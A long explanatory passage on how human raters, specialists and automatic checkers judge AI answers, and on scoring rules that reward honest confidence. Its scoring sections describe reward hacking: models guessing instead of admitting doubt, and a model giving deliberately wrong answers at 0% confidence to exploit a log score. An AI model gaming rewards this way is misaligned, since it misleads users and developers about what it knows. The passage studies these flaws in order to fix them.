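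People had written just as many notes about the harder posts, but fewer volunteers rated those notes. "Not helpful" ratings didn't increase significantly, so the notes mostly failed because too few people rated them. The evidence is limited because only two people assessed each post's difficulty, and they often disagreed. Notes on harder posts also cited slightly fewer sources. A developer can avoid part of the problem by assigning items to raters instead of letting them choose, but can't make them put more effort into the hard ones.

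Waiting for agreement also takes time, although estimates of the delay vary widely. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 15.5 hours in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* Fortune (2025) reported a study by the research group DDIA in which the average fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. The studies cover different notes and periods, and a few very late notes can greatly raise an average. ISD's median, which such notes hardly affect, was just over 15 hours, but the average delay during the hurricanes was 46 hours. Developers collecting training data can usually wait that long, unlike people reading a false post.

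*Fact-check?* also points out that Community Notes volunteers can write a note saying a post is accurate, but the note can't earn the status it needs to be shown. Community Notes therefore publishes only objections, while developers need raters to confirm true claims as well as flag false ones.

Since September 2025, the volunteers have also rated notes written by AI. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system built on Grok models wrote 52% of the notes that earned helpful status in June 2026. People still decide which notes appear. The system was often quicker than human writers. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% in about a year.

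However, Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that runs Community Notes, measured whether volunteers found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. They also trained one of the system's models on what volunteers had previously found helpful. Like RLHF, this risks rewarding mistakes that people overlooked. The 97% accuracy figure predates the AI writers.

### Crowds judging answers from AI

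In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied how crowd workers rate answers written from documents retrieved by search. For each of 65 topics, they had six answers of about 250 words, three by people and three by GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models. They recruited 420 workers through Prolific to compare the answers in pairs, with five workers per pair. The workers answered seven questions about each pair, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic.

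The workers agreed little at first, with an average alpha of 0.19. Gienapp and colleagues then used MACE, which, like the Dawid-Skene procedure, estimates each worker's competence from the ratings alone. Removing roughly the least competent quarter of workers raised alpha to 0.41. Other workers scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, and their alpha was only 0.21 even after the same correction, so comparisons seem to give more consistent ratings.

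MACE gives low scores to workers who disagree with the others. Removing those workers is bound to increase agreement, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.41 is not evidence that the remaining workers were right. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that neither MACE nor extra workers can help if most people fail at the task. To check for this, three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs that the crowd disagreed on most. They hardly agreed either (alpha 0.03), which suggests that the answers in those pairs were too similar to rank.

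None of the seven questions was about factual correctness, which the researchers left out because judging it requires a detailed comparison between an answer and its sources. The workers spent an average of 100 seconds on each pair, about long enough to read 500 words at a brisk pace, which would have left little time for such a comparison. The study therefore supports using crowds to judge clarity and coverage at about 30 cents for five opinions, but it doesn't show that they can judge facts at that price.

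Crowd workers' biases affect how they judge facts. *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) lists 221 cognitive biases, identifies 39 that could affect fact checking and proposes 11 countermeasures. La Barbera and colleagues found that crowd workers' verdicts were affected by overconfidence and by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a claim by the feelings it arouses. Voting cancels a bias only if the bias pushes different raters in different directions. If an answer about a frightening disease alarms most raters, they may all misjudge it in the same way. But some biases can offset others. La Barbera and colleagues found that a bias sometimes made verdicts more accurate, depending on a worker's general tendencies.

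### When the crowd asks a chatbot

Raters can also make the same mistakes because they consulted the same chatbot. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time, and so is the chatbot. If two of them copy its verdict, the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 84.4%. If three copy it, the majority always matches the chatbot, and accuracy falls to 75%.

Raters who consult a better chatbot could give more accurate verdicts than they would on their own. DeepMind's automatic rater, for example, was right 87.7% of the time. But the developer could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money, and wanted human raters partly to catch errors that a machine misses. If the raters consult the model that wrote the answer, or one trained on similar data, it may repeat the error they are supposed to find. Methods such as Dawid-Skene would make this worse, because raters who copy the same source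 agree with each other and so appear reliable.

Gienapp and colleagues found direct evidence of language model use among the 34 freelancers they hired to write answers, not among the crowd workers who compared the answers. They had forbidden language models and told the writers that their work was being recorded. The software saved the text every 300 milliseconds, and the researchers looked for pasted passages, sudden jumps in length, unnaturally even typing and a lack of corrected typos. They caught several cases in a pilot study. In the main study, whose final collection has 903 answers, writers had to redo 86 because the originals failed checks for spam or writing tools. The researchers don't say how many of the 86 involved a chatbot.

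These checks work much less well for ratings. A rater who chooses "true" or "false" leaves only a click and a response time, which look much the same whether the rater searched carefully or copied a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses this problem when the developer has no reference labels. One possible check is to give popular chatbots the same claims and see whether, on claims where the chatbots gave the same verdict, raters still agree with each other more than chance would predict. Raters who did their own research should have found some of the same evidence, including evidence the chatbots missed. Raters who only copied a chatbot should show no extra agreement, unless they used one the developer didn't test.

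## Do specialists judge better, and does auditing beat judging from scratch?

A developer who doubts that a crowd can judge medical or legal claims can pay specialists instead, but this helps only if the claims reach someone who knows the subject. In December 2024, Google reportedly made that less likely for Gemini. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, describes new guidelines for contractors who rated Gemini's answers through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Until then, contractors could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.

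One contractor had thought skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters also judge style, format and other qualities. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood.

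That is partly reasonable, since someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is well laid out. But combined ratings measure accuracy only if Google separates ratings of layout from ratings of accuracy, and leaves out accuracy ratings for claims the rater didn't understand. The contractors' notes would make this possible, but Google didn't say whether it used them that way.

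Raters have since complained about deadlines and training. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, many of them at GlobalLogic. Of these, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted dissatisfied workers, and not all respondents rated chatbot answers. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* relays similar complaints from raters who spoke to the Guardian, including some who had to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge.

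Better-paid raters aren't necessarily specialists in the subject they rate. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while its "super raters" earned $20 or more for the same kind of work because they usually had a master's degree or doctorate. One of the first super raters had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools. A degree in education helps a rater judge whether an explanation is clear, but not whether a drug dose is correct.

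Specialists can also face the same pressures as other raters. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says that a leading AI lab sharply cut the time allowed per task, and that she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Some specialists, like some crowd workers, use chatbots to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes contractors who lost their work rating ChatGPT's answers because they had used AI. Some of the workers the article draws on came through Mercor, a firm that says it hires experts for their judgement and removes anyone it catches using AI.

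### What expertise adds

*MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, compared 30 people with a degree in health or medicine to 30 without a medical background. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer about 2,000 health questions and told it to make about 74% of the answers faulty. Each participant judged 50 answers in two hours, or one every 2.4 minutes. Three language models, all long since replaced, also judged answers, and GPT-4 was the best of the three by a small margin.

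| Where the questions came from | Medical experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 | Calling every answer faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A health website | 81% | 67% | 57% | 75% |
| The public, mostly about medicines | 73% | 58% | 55% | 74% |
| Letters to the US National Library of Medicine | 59% | 51% | 57% | 71% |

The experts beat the laypeople on all three sets, by 8 to 15 percentage points. But on two of the sets, someone who called every answer faulty without reading it would have had higher accuracy than the experts. (The last column uses the mix of answers in the full collection, while participants judged a sample of 500.)

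Agarwal and colleagues therefore relied mainly on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for faulty and sound answers, then averages the two results, so a rater who called every answer faulty would score only about 0.43. Laypeople scored 0.57, GPT-4 0.56 and the experts 0.70, so the experts were better at telling faulty answers from sound ones.

Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may be problems with the labels. One question asked what damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, and GPT-3.5 answered that the user should be very careful because hydrogen peroxide can be damaging. The researchers counted this as faulty because it doesn't properly answer the question, but an expert looking for false statements could reasonably accept it. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' verdicts and the intended labels. Kappa can't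 be higher than raw agreement, so this would require at least 83% accuracy. The experts didn't reach that on any of the three sets, so the kappa and the accuracy figures can't describe the same verdicts.

The experts said they combined their own knowledge with searches of trusted sources such as the NHS website and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Knowing where to look may have helped them as much as knowing the answer. Among the first-pass raters of medical answers, professionals who could rely on memory caught fewer errors than students who had to find a source.

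### Specialists checking their own field

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, gave specialists the harder task of checking deep research reports, which AI agents write by searching the web and combining what they find. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

A pilot suggested that expertise has to match the subject closely. Specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on how models use retrieved documents. A second person from a slightly different field who judged the same claims often deferred to the first, which raised agreement but not accuracy. These were the researchers' impressions, not measured results.

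The specialists in Huang and colleagues' main study were doctoral students who had published in the field they would be checking, such as public health or control theory. Each wrote six research questions. A system from OpenAI, one from Google, and an open-source system based on Qwen-32B wrote the reports. Each specialist then chose one report from each system, picking the ones they felt most confident about checking. The main test has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

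They judged about 40 sentences per report, chosen because they were important to its argument or looked likely to be wrong. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. Of the 143 hidden tests, 23 were supported and 120 contained an error the researchers had planted.

Planting errors is a practical way to get known answers, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. In one report, they changed a rate of about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped two studies' authors. They also changed a sentence that listed perseverance among the factors linked to better listening scores in language learners, so that it called perseverance the primary factor.

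Working alone, the specialists judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 83.9%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Huang and colleagues give one accuracy figure for both kinds of hidden claim, so we can only estimate a range for how many planted errors the specialists missed. The specialists made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 were rejections of supported claims. They therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%. That is far better than the typical medical rater, who missed about four in five, but the specialists were checking selected sentences one at a time and knew that some were tests.

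### Auditing a machine's verdicts

Next, the specialists audited the verdicts of automatic fact checkers. The procedure has four steps:

1. A checker judges every claim and gives its reasons and evidence.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it challenges the label.
3. The specialist compares the checker's case with the case for the current label, and changes the label only if the checker's is stronger.
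4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

Huang and colleagues repeated this three times, each time with a stronger checker. They told the specialists that both people and machines had made mistakes, but not how good the checkers were.

| Round | Checker | Claims needing work | Share of specialists' time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
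| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Together, the three audits took about half as much time as the specialists' initial judgements. Per claim, the first audit took about 55% as long as judging from scratch, and each of the other two took about 30% as long. Building the whole dataset, which also includes five computer science reports that the research team checked, still took more than 400 hours of expert work.

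Huang and colleagues also calculated how accurate the results would have been if the specialists had audited only some of the disputes. Accuracy after three rounds would have reached 76.2% if they had audited a random quarter of the disputes in each round, and 89.5% if they had audited three quarters, almost as high as with all of them.

Another table shows how the specialists' verdicts changed. Adding up its percentages gives 60.8% correct verdicts before the audit and 80.4% after it, so the table must describe the first audit.

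| Specialist alone | Checker | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The specialists had been wrong and the checker right on 40 of the 143 claims, and the audit corrected 32 of them. On another 23 claims, the specialists had been right and the checker wrong. They kept their verdict on 19 of these and changed to a wrong one on 4. The audit therefore produced a net gain of 28 correct verdicts.

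After the audit, the specialists were right on 80.4% of the claims, more than either they or the checker had managed alone. The checker was right on 72.7%, so the specialists can't simply have copied it. If they had settled every dispute correctly, they would have reached 88.8%. On the other 11.2%, both had made the same mistake, so nobody reviewed or corrected those claims, and only a checker that makes different mistakes can expose such errors.

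### What a control group would need to show

Huang and colleagues conclude that specialists are more reliable when they audit than when they judge once from scratch. The gain is large, but the study had no group that rechecked the claims without a machine's help, and several other features of the design could also have raised accuracy.

The specialists' accuracy is hard to interpret because a large share of the hidden claims contained errors. In the first audit, the specialists chose the right side in 51 of 63 disputes, or 81%. Someone who settled every dispute in favour of "unsupported" would have been right about 84% of the time, if the disputed claims had the same mix of sound and faulty ones as the whole hidden set. The specialists may have weighed the arguments well, or they may just have become more suspicious.

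Rejecting every claim would score 83.9%, so suspicion alone can't explain the final score of 90.9%, but it could explain much of it. A rater who catches 95% of errors but also rejects 40% of sound claims would score 89% on the hidden claims. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the sentences in the test were unsupported, and the same rater would score 69% on that set.

Familiarity may also have helped. By the third audit, the specialists could be seeing a claim for the fourth time, and they had spent about 50% more time on the reports than at the end of the first round. DeepMind's pool of crowd workers was more accurate when it returned to the same sentences without help, and specialists might improve this way too.

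The checkers also got stronger from round to round, so better checkers and greater familiarity could each explain some of the later gains. Huang and colleagues recalculated the improvement between the second and third audits for many random selections of the 15 reports and found it statistically significant. This makes it less likely that a few unusual reports produced the gain, but it doesn't show what caused it.

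A better experiment would randomly assign specialists to three groups, all working on the same claims for the same number of hours:

| Group | What it sees on the second pass |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The claims and its own earlier verdicts |
| Alerted | The same, plus a mark on every claim the checker disputes |
| Auditing | The same, plus the checker's verdict and reasons |

If the unaided group improved as much as the auditing group, the benefit would come from taking a second look. If the alerted group did as well as the auditing group, a developer could mark the disputed claims and hide the machine's arguments to reduce the risk of misleading people. We could conclude that the verdicts and reasons themselves help only if the auditing group did clearly better than both other groups.

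About half of the hidden claims should be sound and half faulty, and the researchers should report separately how many errors each group catches and how many sound claims it rejects. They should also use new reports for each checker, so that they don't mistake familiarity with the text for a stronger checker. They should publish the checker's own score in each round, because if the checker alone did as well as the specialists who audited it, the audit would have added nothing to accuracy.

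Huang and colleagues tested whether human auditors were necessary by having the three automated checkers audit each other. In every pairing, the audited verdicts were more accurate on the hidden claims than the original checker's verdicts. A weaker checker auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that finding evidence was harder than choosing between two arguments. However, accuracy was measured on the same hidden claims, so a bias towards "unsupported" could have raised the machines' scores too.

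### Scoring the checkers against the audited labels

Huang and colleagues used the final labels to compare automatic fact checkers on all 621 claims. Each checker used GPT-4.1 unless the table lists another model.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
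| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have beaten the four cheapest checkers. Those four split sentences into atomic claims and mostly compare them with short extracts from search results. That works for a fact like a tower's opening date, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher accepted 99% of them, but its precision implies that it also accepted roughly 70% of the unsupported ones.

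Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to understand the claim's context. It then searches for documents, summarises them and uses further questions to look for details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

DeepFact-Eval still makes mistakes that a specialist can catch. One report said that some researchers propose training dedicated reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim after finding a paper that described another study as having proposed one. The human checker looked at that study, which had used existing language models as judges and hadn't trained a reward model.

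The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because two versions of it took part in the audits and the specialists adopted some of its verdicts as labels. Of the other checkers, only SmolAgents had this advantage, in the first audit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits could fit the labels to a checker's style of reasoning. They plan to have specialists review the labels again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them.

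Tests on older datasets avoid this problem because DeepFact-Eval had no part in creating their labels. It disagreed with 90 of 200 labels from ExpertQA, a collection of answers to specialists' questions. Fourteen of the 90 sentences weren't factual claims. Specialists judged 30 of the other 76 without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They could use search engines and language models, so they may have shared some of its mistakes, but its arguments can't have persuaded them directly.

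The result was less favourable on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with supporting evidence. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's evidence didn't support the label. For the other 17, specialists compared DeepFact-Eval's explanation with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred DeepFact-Eval's in four cases and the original in six, and couldn't decide in seven.

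## How can feedback be scored so that honest doubt pays?

A model that gains nothing by admitting doubt will learn to guess, even if every label is correct. So the accuracy of the labels matters, but so does how the developer turns them into points.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can never do better under this rule by abstaining. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, and an abstention is worth zero. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model wins by 70 points to 60, although it gives 30 wrong answers.

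Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. Asking a model to abstain may not work. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

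Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and announce the marking rule with it:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t ÷ (1 − t) |

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives that penalty for a threshold of 67%.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under this rule, the guesser in the example would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 points, and the model that abstained would still score 60.

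Some exams, including India's JEE, already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want established AI tests to adopt this rule, because adding a few specialised tests for false statements won't change much if all the others still reward guessing. They acknowledge that the rule penalises every error equally, whether it is a wrong birthday or a wrong drug dose.

### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

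A threshold produces only an answer or an abstention. A developer who wants more detail can ask the model for a probability and score it with the Brier score. If the model states confidence c, it loses (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. The expected loss is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= c² − 2pc + p

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

As before, only the first term depends on the stated confidence, so the model does best by stating its true probability. Squaring the difference between c and the outcome is essential. If the model lost the absolute difference instead, one with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

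Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole: a model can give a deliberately false answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it with a method called RLCR, which adds one point for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports that confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero.

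The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here. It deducts −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, with no upper limit. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets. The Brier score can also reward this behavior if the developer gives it twice the weight of correctness, because an honest model's expected score, p − 2p(1 − p), is negative whenever p is below one half.

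Tan and colleagues also prove that the threshold rule and the RLCR reward belong to the same family. Multiplying the threshold points by 1 − t makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. A model with confidence c answers at every threshold below c and abstains at the rest. Adding up its points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives c − c²/2 if the answer is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling both gives the RLCR reward.

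### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, using two sets of questions. One set was maths problems. The other, adapted from HotpotQA, required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both paragraphs in two thirds of the questions.

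| Training → test | Calibration error (ECE), ordinary → RLCR | Accuracy, ordinary → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| HotpotQA → six other datasets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| Maths → maths | 0.26 → 0.10 | 72.9% → 72.7% |
| Maths → five other datasets | 0.49 → 0.25 | 52.5% → 50.9% |

The model became much better calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy there. Its confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

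The reward reduced error more than the opportunity to reflect did. When the researchers prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. A fixed reward sets only one level of caution, but in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user puts in the prompt.

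In an earlier attempt, the model had behaved the same at every threshold. He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm, which samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, each wrong response has a value of −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. Without the division, the values are −1.5 and −7.5. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because large penalties can make training unstable.

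Their version of Qwen3-4B did respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from about 68% to 81%, well short of the 90% requested.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came closer to the threshold. Across all the test questions, its accuracy fell short by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the same model trained with RLCR. When it had to answer every question, it got 64.1% right, about the same as after ordinary training. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the average shortfall was 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 after ordinary training. The model lost fewer points on that test, evidently because it answered less often, but it was hardly any better at picking out the questions it could answer correctly.

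### Repairing a reward model that prefers certainty

All these methods need questions with known answers. RLHF can do without them, but its reward models tend to penalise hedging. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models also favour high confidence scores. They took pairs of answers, one known to be better, and attached random confidence scores that were either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When shown two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one the low score, reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

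Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. The first retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair of answers, so that it gives higher scores when the better answer is stated with high confidence and the worse one with low confidence.

The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The program removes the stated confidence from an answer, obtains the reward model's score r for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent scores:

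reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 10%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%, so low confidence gets the higher reward.

The researchers tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, both now outdated, on six datasets, including school maths, science and general knowledge. These are averages of the Llama results when the model answered without reasoning first. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

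| Version of Llama3-8B | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| RLHF with stated confidence, reward model not repaired | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| RLHF with retrained reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| RLHF with adjusted rewards | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes models more overconfident. But in these averages, ordinary RLHF slightly reduced the calibration error, and the error rose when the biased reward model scored answers that included a confidence rating. Both repairs reduced the error without lowering average accuracy, and scores on a test of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF. The AUC hardly changed, however, so the repaired models had probably learned to state lower confidence overall without getting much better at recognising which answers were wrong.

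The second repair is also not a proper scoring rule. Its reward is linear in c, so a model does best by stating 100% whenever its expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. The reward model can still give a false answer an above-average score.

### From percentages to wording

Stating confidence as a percentage suits a quiz better than an essay. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it would sound unnatural for a model to say it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions. When its answers lead readers to put a 70% probability on various claims, about 70% of those claims should be true.

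The training has two stages:

1. The model learns from examples to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." in long answers.
2. The model writes new answers. A simulated reader, also a program, reads each one and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. A proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with the known answer, and the model receives the score as its reward.

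Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower "probably" opened in 1887, and the reader gives that wrong date an 80% chance of being right. The model loses points for the reader's misplaced confidence, whatever "probably" was meant to convey. It would have lost fewer points if it had written "possibly" and the reader had given the date only a 30% chance. Because the reward depends on the reader's confidence, developers don't need to assign a percentage to each hedge.

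Simulated readers are much cheaper than people, but training will fail if they interpret words differently than people do. Band and colleagues therefore also tested their model, based on the now outdated Llama 2 7B, with human readers. People made better-calibrated predictions from its answers than from those of models trained for factual accuracy, and their predictions were about as accurate or more so. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. It also carried over to biographies in automated tests, without further training.

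A later method, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), rewrites an answer the model has already produced. Several language models first estimate how much confidence each phrase in a collection of hedging phrases conveys. The estimates are distributions, since a phrase like "probably" can suggest a range of probabilities. A language model then rewrites the answer with phrases that match the intended confidence, under instructions to keep its meaning.

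Separating the two tasks lets a developer improve the wording without changing the facts. However, rewriting can't correct a wrong confidence estimate, and language models may not interpret hedges the way people do.

### What a model learns when raters miss errors

The scores in these methods are only as good as the labels behind them. The following calculation is illustrative, not a measured result. Suppose raters approve every right answer and a share m of the wrong ones. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the probability that a rater approves it is:

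p + (1 − p)m

The first-pass medical raters missed about 79% of the errors. At that rate, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has a 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.79 = 0.937 probability of approval. A model trained on the raters' verdicts would learn to state about 94% confidence in such an answer.

| True chance of being right | Confidence the model would learn |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% |
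| 70% | 94% |
| 90% | 98% |

The scoring rule can't prevent this. It rewards a model for stating the true probability of the label, and here the label records approval instead of truth. With these labels, a model that stated the true 70% would have an average Brier loss of 0.115, compared with 0.059 for one that stated 94%. If the developer also tested the second model with these raters, its ECE would be 0, because they would approve 94% of the answers it gave at 94% confidence.

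The threshold rule also fails. At t = 0.75, even an answer that is certain to be wrong has a 79% chance of approval, so the model scores best by never abstaining.

Real raters also reject some right answers, and the 79% comes from individual sections of medical answers, so the figures for whole answers on other subjects will differ. But the calculation leaves out the extra errors that raters miss in confident answers, which would make the problem worse.

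### Correcting the bias with a few careful checks

A developer can measure the bias by having specialists carefully check a small random sample of answers. The sample has to include answers that the raters approved, because those contain most of the errors the raters missed.

The simplest use of the sample is to correct the finished model's confidence. If the model's output gives 94% confidence for a group of answers and specialists find that 70% of them are right, the developer can replace 94% with 70%. Checking 500 answers in that group would estimate the true share to within about 4 percentage points.

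This works less well if the model rounds its confidence. The missed errors compress every true probability into the range from 79% to 100%. In the tests by He and colleagues, the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 10 points. A model like that would have only three levels, 80%, 90% and 100%, for everything from a hopeless guess to a certainty.

The developer can also correct the labels before training. The checked sample provides estimates of m and of r, the share of right answers that raters approve. Counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, the corrected label is:

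(verdict − m) ÷ (r − m)

With m = 0.79 and r = 1, an approval still counts as 1, but a rejection counts as −3.76. A right answer always gets 1, and a wrong one averages 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × (−3.76) = 0, so both match the true labels on average. The developer can then substitute the corrected label for y in c² − 2cy + y, which is the Brier loss expanded for a y of 0 or 1. On average, the model gets the same score as it would with perfect labels.

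The drawback is that each rejection has a very large effect, and so does a small error in m. If specialists check 500 answers and find 150 wrong, their estimate of m has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. An approval probability of 93.7% could then correspond to a true probability between 56% and 77%. Checking 2,000 answers would narrow that range to 64–74%.

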